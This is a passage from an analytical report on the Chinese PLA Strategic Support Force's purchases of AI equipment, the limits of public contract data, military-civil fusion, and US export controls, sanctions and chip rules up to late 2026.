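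The requests for psychological warfare tools were unusually explicit. One was for a deepfake system that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, then swap faces in videos and generate synthetic scenes. Another was for a simulator for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up secrets or access.

Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. This looks more like experimentation than the purchase of finished systems for a whole force. A buyer that runs many cheap trials probably expects some to fail, so a long list of requests may be a poor guide to how much equipment the PLA ended up with.

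### What the notices leave out

The PLA does not publish everything it buys. About a quarter of the 2020 records were confidential or secret and gave little more than a title. Major AI programmes are probably in that group or missing altogether, so the public data would overrepresent cheap, commercially available products. This would also overrepresent small private firms, so state-owned enterprises may receive a larger share of the work than the public notices suggest.

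McFaul and colleagues note that a company that performs well on a public contract may gain access to orders offered by private invitation. A small public award to a firm like EverSec could therefore be all of its military business, or it could have led to further contracts that don't appear in public records.

Even an open notice may be vague about what the buyer wanted or who would use it. Only 232 of the 343 AI contracts from 2020 identified the end user. The researchers often had to infer a product's function from the supplier's website, as with Britronics and Meicheng, and a company that sells several products may have delivered a different one.

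A tender is weaker evidence than a contract award, because the PLA may never find a supplier. In November 2024, the PLA published a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone fulfilled the tender, according to Taipei Times (2025).

Some of the research is also hard to check. CSET has put the raw contract data for 2020 online, so anyone can dispute how a particular order was classified. But the requests from 2023 and 2024 are no longer accessible online, and Probasco and colleagues quote from them without identifying the documents, so readers have to trust their selection and translation.

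### Did military-civil fusion bring in the new suppliers?

Fedasiuk and colleagues credit MCF with improving the PLA's access to private AI companies. They note that some suppliers call themselves "military-civil fusion enterprises" and that many have received money, equipment, staff or information from the state. They also found that 24 of the 273 suppliers (9 per cent) belonged to an official AI industry alliance. This share is weak evidence that the alliance mattered.

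Four years later, McFaul and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether the policy had caused the trend. Of the nontraditional vendors they studied, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was promoting MCF. But China's civilian technology sector was also growing quickly in those years, and even without the policy, some of these companies would probably have existed and looked for government customers.

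The cautious view is better supported, because crediting military-civil fusion would require comparable contract data from before 2015 or a comparison with similar firms that the policy did not reach, and neither study has these. Private companies make much of the world's database and translation software, so any military that started buying such products would soon be buying from private companies.

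MCF could still have made bidding easier, since the authorities built public tender platforms under the policy. McFaul and colleagues see signs of real competition in the bidding results, where nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. However, each notice lists at most three leading bidders. If a small firm regularly finished fourth, those losses would not be recorded, and its success rate would look higher than it was. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

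### The SSF's place in the PLA's AI effort

In late 2022, Gerald Epstein and Amy Nelson concluded in Brookings' *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation* that the SSF would adopt AI for its own missions but would not play a central role in the PLA's AI innovation as a whole.

They reasoned mainly from the division of labour within the PLA. Of the 12 main military uses of AI that China was developing, they judged at least five integral to the SSF's mission, including intelligent satellites and automated cyberattack software. But theatre commands and the Joint Staff Department make the command decisions, and the AI meant to support them is probably developed by the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research academy. The SSF would mostly supply such systems with information.

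The 2020 contracts fit this judgement. The SSF placed 19 per cent of the AI orders in the data, a substantial but far from dominant share. The Academy of Military Sciences placed 34, more than twice as many as the Air Force and Rocket Force combined.

Contracts are a poor measure of innovation, however, because they record only what an organisation bought from others. Software that the SSF's own research institutes wrote for another SSF unit would not normally produce a public tender. Brookings also acknowledges that it was unclear which uses of AI the SSF would pursue. The SSF's public orders in 2020 do not make this much clearer, because they range from translation and weather measurement to drones, and no large programme stands out.

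## Technology transfer, sanctions and export controls

Some of the companies that sold AI equipment to the SSF relied on American chips or investors. Western governments worry that when a foreign company or university sells chips to a Chinese firm, invests in it, or does research with it, the chips, money or knowledge may reach the Chinese military. This can happen even if the foreign partner deals only with civilians, because the same firm may also work for the PLA.

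The argument that foreign chips and investment can help the PLA through civilian companies depends on civilian and military customers sharing suppliers and laboratories, and purchasing records show many who do. It holds whether or not Chinese law compels firms to help the PLA, which analysts dispute. But a company may put imported chips only into its civilian products, and an investor's money may fund work that never reaches the military. A claim that a particular chip or investment helped the SSF therefore requires evidence about that chip or investment.

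### Chips, parts, money and research

The evidence is strongest for chips. In 2020, an SSF unit ordered a text-processing system from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the company used Nvidia processors in its products, including the Tesla P40, a data-centre processor released in 2016 and suited to jobs such as running translation software that has already been trained. Because the finding concerns the company's products in general, we can only infer that the SSF's system probably ran on similar hardware.

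*We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, a 2021 opinion article by a member of the CSET team, mentions a company that won a contract to supply chips to the SSF and had bought a web address combining "Nvidia" and "GPU". The article does not name the company or the chip model, but judging by the address, the company was almost certainly selling Nvidia graphics chips.

Other suppliers mainly resell foreign parts. In August 2020 Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua won a contract to supply intelligent sensor equipment to the rocket maker CASC. A Chinese business directory describes the company as mainly a seller of imported instruments, from makers such as Agilent and Fluke in the United States and Hioki in Japan. The Pentagon had designated CASC a Chinese military company, but the reseller was not on any US list. Such a reseller could supply foreign parts to a restricted buyer,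 although the sensors in this contract may not have been foreign, and the buyer was a state enterprise, not the SSF.

The American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital invested in EverSec, which sold the SSF a platform for detecting cyber threats. This is the clearest link between American capital and an SSF supplier. EverSec said it had customers in every Chinese province, so the SSF was one of many buyers and Sequoia's money may not have funded anything military. Sequoia was also the largest outside shareholder in 4Paradigm, an AI company that sold the Ground Force software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions.

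4Paradigm is also the best example of research ties. In January 2021 it was working on very large databases with the chip maker Intel and the National University of Singapore. This connects a foreign university with a PLA supplier rather than with military researchers, and the supplier's known PLA customer was the Ground Force, not the Strategic Support Force. Computer scientists tend to publish such work, and if they did so here, the PLA could have read it without 4Paradigm's help.

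### How the American controls differ

The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use goods. By default, it refuses a licence if the goods matter to national security and the buyer is a known military user in China. The table gives the main functions of several other tools that cover companies and universities, largely as Fedasiuk and colleagues described them in 2021.

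| Tool | Department | Effect | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Exporters need a licence to supply the organisation | Organisations named on the list |
| Military end-user rules | Commerce | Exporters need a licence for certain goods | Named military users, and others that the exporter knows to be military users |
| Section 1260H list | Defense (now War) | Tells Americans which companies may have ties to the Chinese military | Companies named on the list |
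| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Restricts Americans from investing in the company's shares and other securities | Companies named on the list |

The two Commerce tools could stop a shipment of processors to Glaucus-Tech, but neither would have affected Sequoia's stake in EverSec. Treasury's list restricts investment but not trade in goods.

An Entity List entry is hard to get around legally. If one policy for a shipment would allow a licence and another requires refusal, the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses it, according to the bureau's *Entity List* page. Entries also tend to last, because a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change one, according to the bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities*.

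SSF units hardly needed their own entries on the Entity List, since they belonged to the PLA and were plainly military users. The listings matter more for the organisations around the SSF, and the US government's stated grounds seldom tie those organisations to one branch of the military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022) covers seven space, aerospace and related technology organisations, listed on the ground that they acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. None was an SSF unit. They worked in the SSF's field and some may well have supplied it, but the stated ground concerns the Chinese military as a whole.

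The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) listed Harbin Engineering University for seeking American goods for PLA programmes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*, a law firm's summary of a later round, describes many of the newly listed entities as major AI chip businesses with close ties to bodies that support the military. It mentions military-civil fusion in connection with the PLA's air force and navy.

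Harbin Engineering University (a different institution from Harbin Institute of Technology, the SSF's partner from 2017) was added to the list in June 2020. The listing limited what the university could buy from America, but not what it could sell to the PLA. In the purchasing data for April to November of that year, it won four AI-related contracts, as many as any other supplier, and several military buyers wanted its software for recognising underwater targets.

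### The Equifax charges

The US government's most detailed case against probable SSF members concerns hacking. In February 2020 prosecutors announced charges against four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute for breaking into Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese military personnel charged with computer fraud, economic espionage and wire fraud* accuses them of stealing trade secrets and personal data. A second Justice Department release puts the number of Americans affected at nearly 150 million.

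According to the indictment quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The US says the Chinese military hacked Equifax. Here's how*, the hackers ran about 9,000 queries on Equifax's system and packed the results into an archive of 49 directories. They then split the archive into 600-megabyte pieces and downloaded these to a server in the Netherlands.

The Justice Department describes the 54th Research Institute as "a component of the Chinese military". Costello and McReynolds list the institute as part of the SSF. If they are right, the four accused were working for the SSF at the time, more than a year after its creation. The indictment is an accusation that prosecutors would still have to prove at trial. China's foreign ministry rejected it the next day and said the Chinese government and military never steal trade secrets through hacking.

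William Barr, then US attorney general, said that such thefts "can feed China's development of artificial-intelligence tools". Records on that many people could be useful for training software or choosing espionage targets, but Barr was describing a possible use, and the charges are about the theft. All four defendants are soldiers, so the case is evidence about the SSF's own cyber operations and adds little about how it used civilian companies or universities.

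### Commercial satellites

The US sanctioned two Chinese satellite companies over Russia's war in Ukraine, not over links to the SSF. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety, which it accused of supplying radar images of Ukraine to a Russian firm for the Wagner mercenary group. Chang Guang, which runs the Jilin-1 imaging satellites, came under US sanctions the same year, also over images for Wagner. The cases suggest that Chinese commercial satellites take images good enough for an army to want, which is one of the things the argument about military-civil fusion in space depends on.

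The US Defense Intelligence Agency made that argument in October 2026, in the third edition of its report *Challenges to Security in Space*. The agency counted more than 510 Chinese intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites by mid-2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026). Many had commercial or civil missions, but the agency judges that the PLA can use their data too. It also accuses Chinese imaging companies of supplying state actors that Western providers refuse to serve because those actors support weapons proliferation.

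A satellite's ability to serve the PLA is not evidence that the PLA has used it. Still, the case for military use is stronger for satellites than for database software, because a naval analyst can use an image of a harbour without adapting it. The PLA also manages China's whole space programme, so civil satellites are always closely linked to potential military users. The agency's assessment covers the PLA as a whole, and any military use of this data today would involve the SSF's successors.

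*Pulling Latin America into China's Orbit*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that China's fusion policy and defence mobilisation laws give the PLA access to space infrastructure in other countries, including ground stations. The SSF ran China's tracking stations, so it would have been the most likely user. But a right of access under Chinese law does not establish whether or how the military has used any particular station.

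China's state media answered the Defense Intelligence Agency within a day. The Global Times article *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026) quotes the military commentator Song Zhongping, who likened the US position to a "thief crying stop the thief". He argued that the United States is building up its own weapons in orbit and needs a threat to justify them. This may be fair about American motives, but it does not answer the narrower claim that the PLA can use data from commercial satellites.

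### Why the lists miss most suppliers

Fedasiuk and colleagues checked the 273 known suppliers of AI equipment from 2020 against the Entity List, the Section 1260H list and Treasury's investment list, and found that only 22 (8 per cent) faced specific restrictions. Little had changed by 2023 and 2024, when the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions that McFaul and colleagues studied were not under US sanctions.

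These figures probably make the controls look weaker than they are, because they count a tiny software firm and a giant like CETC as one supplier each, and some of the small firms may never buy anything American. The military end-user rules can also block a sale to an unlisted company if the exporter knows what the buyer does. But an American distributor has little chance of finding out that a software company with 30 employees once sold a program to an SSF unit.

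Adding companies to the Entity List one by one is slow. According to *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, each addition takes months of planning and a rigorous review by several agencies. A misspelt or incomplete name can make the entry useless, and a company can change its name. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security had seven officers to review every application to sell to organisations on the list, while it handled more than 30,000 licence applications of all kinds a year.

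Tens of thousands of Chinese companies hold licences to supply the PLA. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related contract in 2023 and 2024. Many of the contracts were small, and a firm could have finished the work before the committee agreed to add it to the export-control list.

Listing far more organisations would have drawbacks too. Many of the companies and universities in the contract data also do civilian work, and a rule that treated them all as arms makers would end research with no military value. McFaul and colleagues want the US government to judge cases on evidence, so that it can obstruct the PLA and still let "benign and beneficial" cooperation continue. This is sensible, but the bureau was short of staff for such detailed investigations.

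### From lists of companies to rules on chips

The CSET team member's article suggested screening broad categories of technology instead of individual companies. US policy has since moved a long way in that direction, at least for chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has repeatedly extended its controls on advanced AI chips, and a November 2023 rule requires a licence even when the buyer is a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary. The department confirmed in May 2026 that this rule was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

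The United States has also loosened some controls. On 15 January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began deciding case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires safeguards against military use and a list of customers in China who will use the chips remotely. Military-civil fusion makes the condition on military use the hardest to check, because a genuine civilian company can also sell to the PLA.

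Remote use was the largest remaining gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media use to recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

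"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or a linked group of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

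The bureau says it fears that Chinese companies will train or run advanced models that could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The SSF used to handle the last three, and the Cyberspace Force now does. However, the rule applies to companies because they are headquartered in China, whether or not they have ever sold anything to the military. The bureau therefore does not have to find and name thousands of small suppliers, but the rule also restricts many companies that have nothing to do with the PLA.

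The rule would also have done little to stop the SSF's known purchases. A Tesla P40 scores below 400 on the bureau's measure, too low to count as an advanced chip. Such hardware can run translation or image-sorting software of the kind the SSF ordered in 2020. Training a leading language model takes thousands of advanced chips, so the rule could hold back the companies that build these models, and therefore any PLA unit that wants to use one. But once a model exists, a military user may need only a few chips to run it.

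Chip controls may also help China in the long run. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that American experts warn that cutting the PLA off from advanced foreign chips could speed the growth of China's own chip industry. In the short run, a shortage would probably hurt. The same study cites a paper in which researchers at China's industry ministry estimated that China imported more than 90 per cent of its high-end chips and 99 per cent of its central processors. Those estimates are at least five years old, and how much the controls slow the PLA now depends largely on how far Chinese manufacturers have closed the gap since.

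Congress may tighten the rules further. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would write control of remote access into law. Some senators also want Congress to be able to review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. In early December 2026, members were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).
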